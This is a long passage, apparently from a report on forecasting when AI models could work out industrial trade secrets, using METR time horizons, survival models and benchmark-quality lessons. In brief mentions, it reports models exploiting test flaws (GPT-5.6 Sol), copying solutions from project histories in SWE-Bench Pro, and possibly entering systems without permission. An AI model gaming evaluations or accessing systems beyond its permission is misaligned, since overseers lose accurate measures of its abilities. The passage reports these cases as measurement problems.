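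Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50% and have no upper limit, so a line fitted to them can keep rising without predicting a success rate above 100%. The three results have log-odds of −2.20, −1.10 and −0.20. The best-fitting straight line is at −1.17 in month 6 and rises by 0.166 a month, so it reaches zero, or 50% success, at about month 13. It reaches 1.39, the log-odds of 80% success, at about month 21.

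Twenty secrets per round are too few to support dates that precise. Once the tester allows for chance in each score, the 95% interval runs from about month 9 to month 39 for the 50% crossing, and from month 15 to month 85 for the 80% crossing. With 200 secrets per round and the same percentages, the intervals would shrink to months 12 to 15 for the 50% crossing and months 19 to 27 for the 80% crossing. These intervals assume that each round tests a new sample of secrets from the class.

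The intervals also assume that the line stays straight, and three points can't show whether it will. If 40% of the schedules depended on private ageing tests that no model can replace, the success rate could never exceed 60%. A curve with that ceiling also fits the three results well. It crosses 50% at about month 14, almost the same date as before, but never reaches 80%. Forecasting when the success rate will reach 80% therefore requires evidence about the hardest secrets in the class, which early tests don't provide.

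A tester who has run only one test can estimate the rate of improvement from other benchmarks. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) collects several that researchers have run repeatedly. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code, and MLE-Bench tests them on 75 past machine learning contests. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

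| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Log-odds gained per month | Months to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) | 0.29 | 8 |
| MLE-Bench | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) | 0.14 | 16 |
| OpenAI tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 0.15 | 15 |
| OpenAI tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | 0.18 | 12 |

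If models can work out 10% of a class of secrets today, they might therefore work out half of them in eight to sixteen months. That range is probably too short for most industrial secrets, because all four tests involve computer work and people tend to cite benchmarks on which scores have risen. Part of the gain on the first two tests also comes from better agent programs around the models, though a rival can use those too.

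### When the crossing falls between two tests

If a model cannot work out a schedule at month 6 but can at month 12, the schedule became reproducible at some unknown point in between. Statisticians call this interval censoring. A tester who records month 12 as the date overstates how long secrets last by about three months on average.

The tester can often narrow the interval afterwards, because the capabilities of public models change mostly with new releases. If three new models came out in months 7, 9 and 11, running each of them on the schedule would tie the crossing to a release date. This only works while the older models remain available.

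The 20 schedules in the example show how to estimate a rate from censored data. Two were already reproducible at the start, so the tester knows only that they crossed earlier. Of the other 18, three crossed in the first six months, four crossed in the next six, and 11 had not crossed by month 12. Eighteen schedules entered the first interval and 15 entered the second, which makes 33 chances to cross. Seven did, or 21% per half-year. This corresponds to a constant yearly rate of:

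$$\frac{-\ln(1 - 7/33)}{0.5} \approx 0.48$$

Treating each crossing as if it happened on the day of the test would give 0.42 instead. The true rate may also be rising, since 17% of the remaining schedules crossed in the first half-year and 27% in the second, but seven crossings are too few to tell.

The calculation assumes that once one model can reproduce a schedule, later models can too. A newer model may still fail by chance, so the tester should count a schedule as reproducible only when the model succeeds in most of several fresh runs.

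### How METR measures time horizons

Some holders need an estimated date sooner than they can run a test. They can start with how long a skilled person would need to reproduce the secret, then estimate when models will be able to complete tasks that long. The best-known data on the length of tasks models can complete come from METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then makes six attempts at every task,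 and METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, the value of t at which p is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable.

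Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time. METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. News reports often give a figure of about four months.

### From a horizon to a date

If a secret would take a practitioner T hours, the current horizon is H hours and the doubling time is D, the wait is:

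$$D \times \log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Reproducing a secret that needs 160 practitioner hours would require a horizon ten times as long, or 3.3 more doublings. Measured from the model's 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, the same secret is 5.7 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Wait for 50% reliability | Wait for 80% reliability |
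|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 21 months | 37 months |

Projected from spring 2026, a public model's chance of working out the secret would reach 50% between early 2027 and early 2028, and 80% between late 2027 and mid-2029. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% horizon as four hours, which would bring the 80% dates forward by one to two months.

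A holder who worries about less reliable attacks has less time. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours already has about a one in eight chance of completing a 160-hour task, based on the curve through those two points. That chance probably varies from secret to secret. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

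### Errors in the horizon

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using, because the suite had so few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. A forecast for a secret that would take a person 160 hours to work out therefore has to extrapolate to ten times the longest reliable measurement.

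How METR scores cheating can affect the projected date more than the doubling time does. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that exploited flaws in the test counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust. The gap between them is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At 270 hours, the lens maker's 160-hour secret would already be reproducible, while at 11.3 hours it would have about 15 months left. The lower figure suits a trade secret forecast better because exploiting flaws in a test doesn't help an agent work out a curing schedule.

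Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a projected date by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

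Leaving out people who failed also makes tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The effect could be larger for trade secrets, where many practitioners will fail. In the invented baseline of 12 practitioners, METR's method would use only the five successful times and give an estimate of 17 hours for the schedule, although most of the group hadn't finished after 40 hours. The ratio T/H will be wrong unless the tester measures the secret and the model's benchmark tasks in the same way.

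Doubling the time a task takes people may not always add the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, which may partly explain the 89-day doubling time. This is a reason to prefer the slower trends for secrets that would take a person a long time to work out.

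Reproducing some secrets takes many hours but is not a long task in METR's sense. As METR points out, solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many agents could probably share much of the work of organising the data in *Torma*, for example. For a customer list or a compilation, the forecaster should use the length of the longest indivisible part, which may be an hour or less. If the forecaster used the total hours instead, the projected date would be years too late.

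### Whether the trend will hold

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

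Progress may also be speeding up, in which case a constant doubling time would give dates that are too late. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

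Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement, because forecasts of how long trade secrets will last depend partly on evidence that is itself a trade secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

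The cause matters because spending can't grow this fast forever, but AI that improves AI research might keep accelerating. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the lens maker's 160-hour secret would reach 50% after about 12 months instead of 13, and 80% after 18 months instead of 23. The assumption makes more difference for secrets that take more hours to work out.

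### Evidence from real research work

OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks point to later dates. A rough way to convert them into horizons is to treat the 2-to-4-hour band as a 2.8-hour task and the 4-to-8-hour band as a 5.7-hour task, then draw a curve like METR's through the two success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. A 160-hour secret is 6.2 doublings beyond that, so at that rate a model would have an even chance of reproducing it in spring 2029.

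In the same calculation, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. At that pace, 80% reliability on a 160-hour secret would be more than a decade away. This projection is too uncertain to plan around, because success rates on tasks of two to eight hours are weak evidence about 16-minute tasks. But Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at about nine, after adjusting OpenAI's for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

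Part of that gap arises because the two sides count different people's hours. METR times people as new to the task as a freelancer would be, while someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If the lens maker's 160 hours came from its own chemists, the same work might take a newcomer up to 1,600 hours, which adds up to 3.3 doublings. Rival engineers fall in between, since they know coatings but not this company's ovens.

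Messier work probably explains much of the rest. Even within computer work at OpenAI, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Extrapolating from software to factory work is a larger step still. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored by computer. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon on coating problems were a tenth of its software horizon, the forecast would need another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. The tester can check this ratio by running the model on a few former coating secrets that practitioners have already been timed solving.

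A longer horizon also doesn't shorten physical trials. If working out the schedule requires three rounds of ageing tests of two months each, a rival needs at least six months even with a perfect model. The forecaster should add the trial time separately.

### How fast secrets disappear

A company with hundreds of secrets may care less about the date for any one of them than about how many will be left in two years. Insurers and medical researchers answer this kind of question with survival models. The main ingredient is a yearly rate of loss, often called a hazard. If secrets can be lost through human rediscovery or through AI, and the two causes act independently, the rates add up. The share that survives t years is:

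$$S(t) = e^{-(h_{\text{human}} + h_{\text{AI}})\,t}$$

If people work out secrets at a rate of 0.1 a year and AI models at 0.3 (both rates are invented), the combined rate is 0.4, and 45% of the secrets remain secret after two years. At the human rate alone, 82% would. Adding AI shortens the time until half have been worked out from about seven years to 21 months.

The tester can estimate the AI rate from repeated tests. If the rate were 0.48, as for the curing schedules, instead of 0.3, 32% of the secrets would be left after two years. If it started at 0.3 but doubled each year, 22% would be left.

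An average rate hides differences between secrets. Suppose half of the company's secrets have an AI rate of 0.6 and the other half have a rate of zero because they depend on tests that no model can replace. The average is still 0.3, but 53% of the secrets survive two years instead of 45%, and 32% survive five years instead of 14%, because the easy secrets are lost early and the hard ones remain. A company that applies the average rate to every secret will therefore underestimate how many survive and overestimate how long its easiest ones will last.

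### Human base rates

The rate at which human rivals rediscover secrets is hard to estimate because they seldom announce it. The best-known evidence comes from Edwin Mansfield, who surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year, and learned of a decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months.

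An average of one year would mean a rate of about 1.0 per year, ten times the figure in the example. But Mansfield counted every way information reached rivals, including through departing employees, suppliers and customers. He also asked about new technology in general, much of which anyone could buy and take apart. A secret process that leaves no trace in the product should last longer.

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied copying more directly in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), using 48 new products. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented, commercially successful products within four years, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.23. These figures are also an imperfect guide, because a patent discloses the invention, and because a rival can imitate a product without learning how the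 original company makes it.

The history of simultaneous invention shows that independent rediscovery is common, but not how common. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. It has no matching list of discoveries that only one person made, so the count doesn't give a rate of rediscovery.

Occasionally the dates of a secret's discovery, rediscovery and disclosure are all known. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of encryption that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977. Human rediscovery took four years, but the public didn't know it was a rediscovery until GCHQ revealed Cocks's work in 1997.

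For the lens maker, a human rate of 0.1 to 0.25 seems reasonable for process settings that nobody can determine by examining the lens, and a much higher rate for anything visible in the product. Both rates should come from the years before AI tools were common. Rivals now use AI in their own research, so using a human rate measured today would count part of the AI effect twice.

### Obsolescence as a competing event

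A secret can also lose its value while remaining secret. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a recent example, *CreateAI Holdings v. Bot Auto*. CreateAI was a pioneer in self-driving trucks but wound down that business in the United States. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which continued to develop such trucks, and CreateAI accused the new company of misappropriating its technology.

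The claimed secrets included CreateAI's methods for labelling road images. Its trucks relied on convolutional neural networks, an older kind of image-recognition system that people had to train by labelling huge numbers of pictures. Bot Auto used a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which needed far less hand labelling. The former chief executive testified that the older material was "intrinsically incompatible" with it.

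On 15 September 2026, a Texas appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant CreateAI a temporary injunction. The evidence suggested that the labelling methods were of little use to Bot Auto. Brown notes that the ruling does not establish that obsolescence ends a trade secret. The court was reviewing a preliminary decision, and it also relied on problems with secrecy and the lack of irreparable harm.

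Statisticians treat obsolescence as a competing event, because a secret that has become worthless can no longer be lost to AI in any way that matters. Suppose the lens maker's secrets become obsolete at a rate of 0.2 a year, on top of 0.1 for people and 0.3 for AI. After two years:

| What has happened | Without obsolescence | With obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Still secret and valuable | 45% | 30% |
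| Lost to AI | 41% | 35% |
| Lost to human rediscovery | 14% | 12% |
| Obsolete | – | 23% |

The share lost to AI falls from 41% to 35% even though AI is just as capable in both columns. A forecaster who ignored obsolescence would overstate both how many valuable secrets the company will lose to AI and how many it will have left. The two causes may also be linked, since AI can speed up the research that makes an old process obsolete, and simply adding the rates doesn't account for that link.

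### Asking forecasters

People can take account of things that the other methods leave out, such as a new kind of model or a change in how companies release them. To get a useful answer, the tester has to write a question that someone can later settle without argument. Clark, for example, gives a probability of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". People could disagree for years about whether a system plausibly could. A question for the lens maker might be:

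*In the test that the named tester runs in October 2027, will at least one public model work out 20 or more of the 40 curing schedules, with frozen retrieval, $200 and ten attempts per schedule, and every temperature within 5°C?*

The question writer should also specify what happens if the tester never runs the test, and list which models count as public. The tester can give forecasters a description of the class of secrets, a few former secrets of similar difficulty and the results of earlier rounds, so they don't need to see the live secrets.

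It's better to ask about several test dates than for a single year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that models will have crossed the threshold by the October 2027 test, 45% by October 2028 and 70% by October 2030. The tester can score these answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the crossing falls between the 2027 and 2028 tests, the score is:

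$$\frac{(0.20-0)^2 + (0.45-1)^2 + (0.70-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.14$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The tester doesn't need to know when between the two tests the secret became reproducible.

Past panels have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It later compared their forecasts with events up to mid-2025. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. AI also reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability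 and experts 8.6%. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

Specialists who follow the data closely have made the same mistake. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made predictions for 2026. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by February her predictions for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. According to Clark, she has since said that it would not be unreasonable to expect about 100 hours.

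Moving forecasts earlier to correct for this is probably right for a question about a benchmark score, such as the one above. It's less clearly right for the question a holder cares about most, which is when a rival will have the secret process running in its own factory, because Naam's comparison suggests that forecasts based on benchmarks have been far too optimistic about real work. The tester should therefore ask the panel the two questions separately and keep a separate record of the panel's accuracy on each.

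## Repeating the measurement and reporting it

A forecast goes out of date whenever a developer releases a better model, so the tester has to repeat the test at each major public release and keep enough of it unchanged to compare the results. The tracking programme described here is a proposal, and it should guard against problems that have already affected several AI benchmarks.

### A core, a reserve and a practice set

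Repeated use can spoil a test by exposing its questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark on Thai law, cites researchers who wrote a private version of a public arithmetic test. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private one.

NitiBench+ divides its 1,670 questions into three parts. New models take a fixed test of 500, because running the whole benchmark each time would cost too much. Another 498 are public, and the remaining 672 are a reserve that will replace the test questions if those leak.

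The plan for sampling 200 trade secrets could use a similar split. From each class of 40, the tester would randomly draw 20 for the core, 6 for practice and 14 for the reserve. The tester would use the practice secrets to get a new model working properly, for example by choosing an agent program and fixing faulty tools. METR does this on a small separate set of tasks before its main test, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

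Every new model is tested on the same core secrets. The reserve secrets replace core ones when needed, and once a year they can also be used to check for leaks. If the newest model scores much higher on the core than on the reserve, the core has probably leaked. But with 100 core secrets and 70 in reserve, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points, so this check would catch only a large leak.

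The tester should retire a secret as soon as a patent application, court record or leak discloses it. Publishers of educational tests watch for questions that get easier over time, which may mean that test takers have shared them. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes tools for this. Every question gets easier as AI models improve, so the tester should look for a secret whose success rate rises much faster than those of other secrets in its class.

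### Linking one version of the test to the next

Replacing secrets can change how hard the test is. In an invented example, a model works out 8 of the 20 core curing schedules, or 40%. Four of those eight then appear in patents, and the tester replaces them from the reserve. The same model works out only one of the replacements, so it now scores 5 out of 20. A better model then scores 8 out of 20 on the new core. Anyone comparing the two models' published scores would see 40% both times and conclude that nothing had improved.

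Running the older model on both versions corrects this. Its odds of success halved, from 8:12 to 5:15. Doubling the newer model's odds of 8:12 gives 16:12, or a success rate of about 57% on the old scale. The correction is rough because there are only 20 secrets, and it assumes that the replacements made the test harder for both models to the same degree.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) calls benchmark results "versioned events" and argues that long-run comparisons need explicit links between versions. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it reran 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR had also changed the software that runs its agents, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the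 old and new software and found that the software explained only a small part of the change.

METR left some models out because they were no longer publicly available. Anyone testing models on trade secrets should therefore rerun older ones while they are still available, and keep at least one with downloadable weights in every round. That model's weights don't change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed.

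The tester also needs to keep the result of every run on every secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models using average scores because results for individual questions often weren't available. With that method, splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight arbitrarily.

### Renewing the practitioner baseline

Baselines also go out of date because practitioners are adopting AI. METR (2026) found this when it tried to update a study of experienced software developers, whose tasks had taken 19% longer with AI in early 2025. METR started a second study that August, again randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. For developers who took part in both studies, AI appeared to cut the time by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase.

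METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Participants in a trade secret test can't choose their tasks, but they can refuse to join or quit when they learn they must work without AI. The tester should pay well and count everyone assigned to a group, including those who quit. Recruiting a group without AI may become impossible within a few years, so it makes sense to test a large one early and keep the result as a baseline. The tester can then measure a new baseline for experts using AI about once a year. Courts could use these dated baselines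 to judge what experts could have done at the time of an alleged theft.

Each baseline has to specify which AI tools people used and for what. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgement with that of experts, gave the experts an AI coding assistant but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Mixing times from people working with and without AI can distort a forecast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that people with AI finish sooner, which shortens a model's measured time horizon even if the model is no worse. Suppose practitioners need 160 hours to work out the lens maker's secret without AI, but only 40 with it. A forecaster who compared those 40 hours with a horizon based on people working without AI would set the date two doublings too early, or eight months at a four-month doubling time.

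### A fitting error at METR

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves of success against task length. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay a projected date by a little over a month if horizons double every four months.

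A test on simulated data would probably have caught the error. The tester invents a model with a 12-hour horizon, generates many sets of random passes and failures for it, and runs the analysis on each set. If the estimates don't average about 12 hours, the analysis is biased.

METR found in its review that improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the horizon. A tester can look for this problem by artificially improving some results and checking whether the projected date moves later.

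### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

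In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that these features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

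To prevent this confusion, the tester should report the set-up with every published score and run at least one older model in any new set-up. ARC Prize now publishes labelled scores from both the standard set-up and the developer's own. For trade secrets, the standard set-up is better for comparing models over time, but the developer's own is better for estimating when models cross the threshold, because a rival would use whatever works best.

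### Faulty questions in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that a model's fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details missing from the problem description, such as a specific function name.

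The audit also found that every leading model tested had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation, after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but only about 70% of the tasks worked properly. Some of the passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or the models remembered details that the tasks left out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions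 from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An audit before launch would have caught many of these faults. For each trade secret, someone who knows the answer but didn't write the question should check that a complete answer passes and an incomplete one fails. After each round, reviewers should recheck the questions that every model failed and any surprising successes.

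Experts should also regrade a sample of answers by hand. METR (2026) compared automated SWE-bench scores with the judgements of software maintainers. The maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' fixes was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores, on a scale where the original human fixes score 100%.

### False alarms

Suppose a tester tries a model on 100 secrets and the model has a 2% chance of guessing each one by luck. The chance of at least one lucky hit is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a single hit is almost no evidence that the model can work out that secret.

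Counting only secrets that the model also works out in a second, independent run reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 4% per test. But a tester who tries five models every quarter runs 20 tests a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 55%. A better rule is to follow each first success with five new runs and require at least three more successes. This lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%, and a secret that the model works out 80% of the time still passes the check 94% of the time.

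Repeating the run doesn't help if the question gives away the answer, because the model will get the same hint each time. Someone else should reword the question for the later runs.

A whole class can also seem to cross the threshold by luck. If a model's true success rate on curing schedules is 45%, it has about a 32% chance of working out at least 20 of 40 and reaching a 50% threshold. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, addresses this problem by comparing the whole Wilson interval with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, its rule is to ask more questions instead of giving a verdict.

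That rule sets the threshold at 27 of the 40 schedules, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%. But a model with a true rate of 60% would pass only about one time in five, so a small test would often be inconclusive.

AusClinBench's plan set the threshold at 90%, but the researchers raised it to 95% after they knew the results of an earlier version. They disclosed the change. A trade secret tester with a good reason to change a threshold after seeing earlier results should report the results under both thresholds.

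### What counts as public

A developer may release a model to different groups at different times. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to some organisations first, and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following days. AI developers may have a model for longer than that before anyone outside sees it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that leading AI companies often use new models for their own research before release. They warn that the gap between internal and public systems could widen if AI speeds up that research.

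A model counts as public only once the developer stops choosing who can use it. The tester should record a separate date for each kind of access:

| Access | Who can use the model | Why the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Customers the developer selects | A rival may be one of them |
| Paid or free service | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms | It is the closest match to what people in the trade could readily do |
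| Downloadable | Anyone with suitable hardware | The developer can't take the model back |

A developer may also sell a model to everyone but reserve its most capable features for approved customers. The tester should test the version each group gets. If the ordinary version refuses to analyse a competitor's product, the refusal counts as a failure for the paid date, even if approved customers get an answer.

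The date of a crossing is the day the successful model became available to that group, rather than the day a tracker tested it, which may be weeks later.

### Who holds the secrets and what they publish

An independent testing body should hold the questions and run the test, while the trade-secret holders keep the answers until grading. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that relying on a trusted third party creates bottlenecks and that developers often can't share proprietary model weights with one. Without the weights, the testing body would have to send its questions to the developer's servers. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with private live questions, acknowledges that it doesn't rotate these questions and sends them to some providers on standard terms.

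Outsiders need some way to check a private test. *AgentFairBench* (2026) lets a third party audit its private set without seeing it. It gives every private item a hash and adds a "canary," a unique string that can reveal whether the file was included in training data.

The testing body could adapt its published report from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse. Under this standard, a report should include the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and details of any human baseline. It should also describe what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Sensitive details go to an independent third party, which contributes a statement to the report. A trade secret report would also need to include the cost per success and the kind of access.

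The published report should give results by class of secret and never by named secret. Reporting that a public model can work out one company's curing schedule would show rivals which secret to go after and which model to use. But without results for each question, outsiders couldn't check individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results, partly because they show which questions are faulty. A reasonable compromise is to give them to an auditor and publish results only for classes with at least ten secrets from three or more holders.

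Secret holders and AI developers both have a stake in the scores. A holder wants its secrets to look hard to work out when it is licensing or defending them. A developer may want high scores for advertising and low ones when someone accuses its model of exposing secrets. NitiBench+ cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, which found that developers had tested dozens of private variants and published the best.

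The testing body should publish the results of every completed test run on a released model and say who paid for the test. Trade secret holders should first learn the results for their own secrets privately, but neither they nor developers should be able to block publication of the results for a class of secrets.

### What to do at a crossing

A holder should first find out whether the secret has leaked, because it may be possible to fix a leak but not to remove a model's ability. If the model can work the secret out from public information, the holder can apply for a patent or plan for the loss, for example by licensing the secret while it still has value. Patenting may no longer be possible. In the United States, a company that has sold products made with a secret process for more than a year may have lost the right to patent the process. Someone challenging a patent might also cite the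 model's ability to assemble the invention from public sources as evidence that it was obvious.

A court could treat the result as evidence of what competitors could have done, provided the model was available on the relevant date and the test matched the claimed secret. A score for the whole class of secrets would be weak evidence about any one of them.

A developer could review what its model helps with and look for runs in which the model repeated leaked material or entered systems without permission. This would make more sense than refusing all reverse engineering, which would block a lawful activity.

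None of these decisions should depend on a single threshold. A model that goes from 49% to 51% has barely changed, and the score may be less exact than it looks. In a piece published by METR (2026), one of the main authors on its time horizon research warns that many people overstate the precision of those measurements. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

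When a holder should act also depends on what the action costs. Suppose patenting a secret would cost its holder $2 million by giving up its lead over rivals, but would save $10 million if a rival was otherwise going to work the secret out. Patenting pays once the chance of a rival working it out exceeds 20%. If patenting cost $8 million and the potential saving were the same, it would pay only above 80%.

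A fixed threshold still prevents anyone from redefining success after seeing the results, and holders can look more closely when it is crossed. Checking for leaks takes little enough effort to do at the first confirmed hit. Publishing a patent application can't be undone, so the holder should first wait until a model its rivals can use has repeatedly worked out that particular secret, at a price they would pay.
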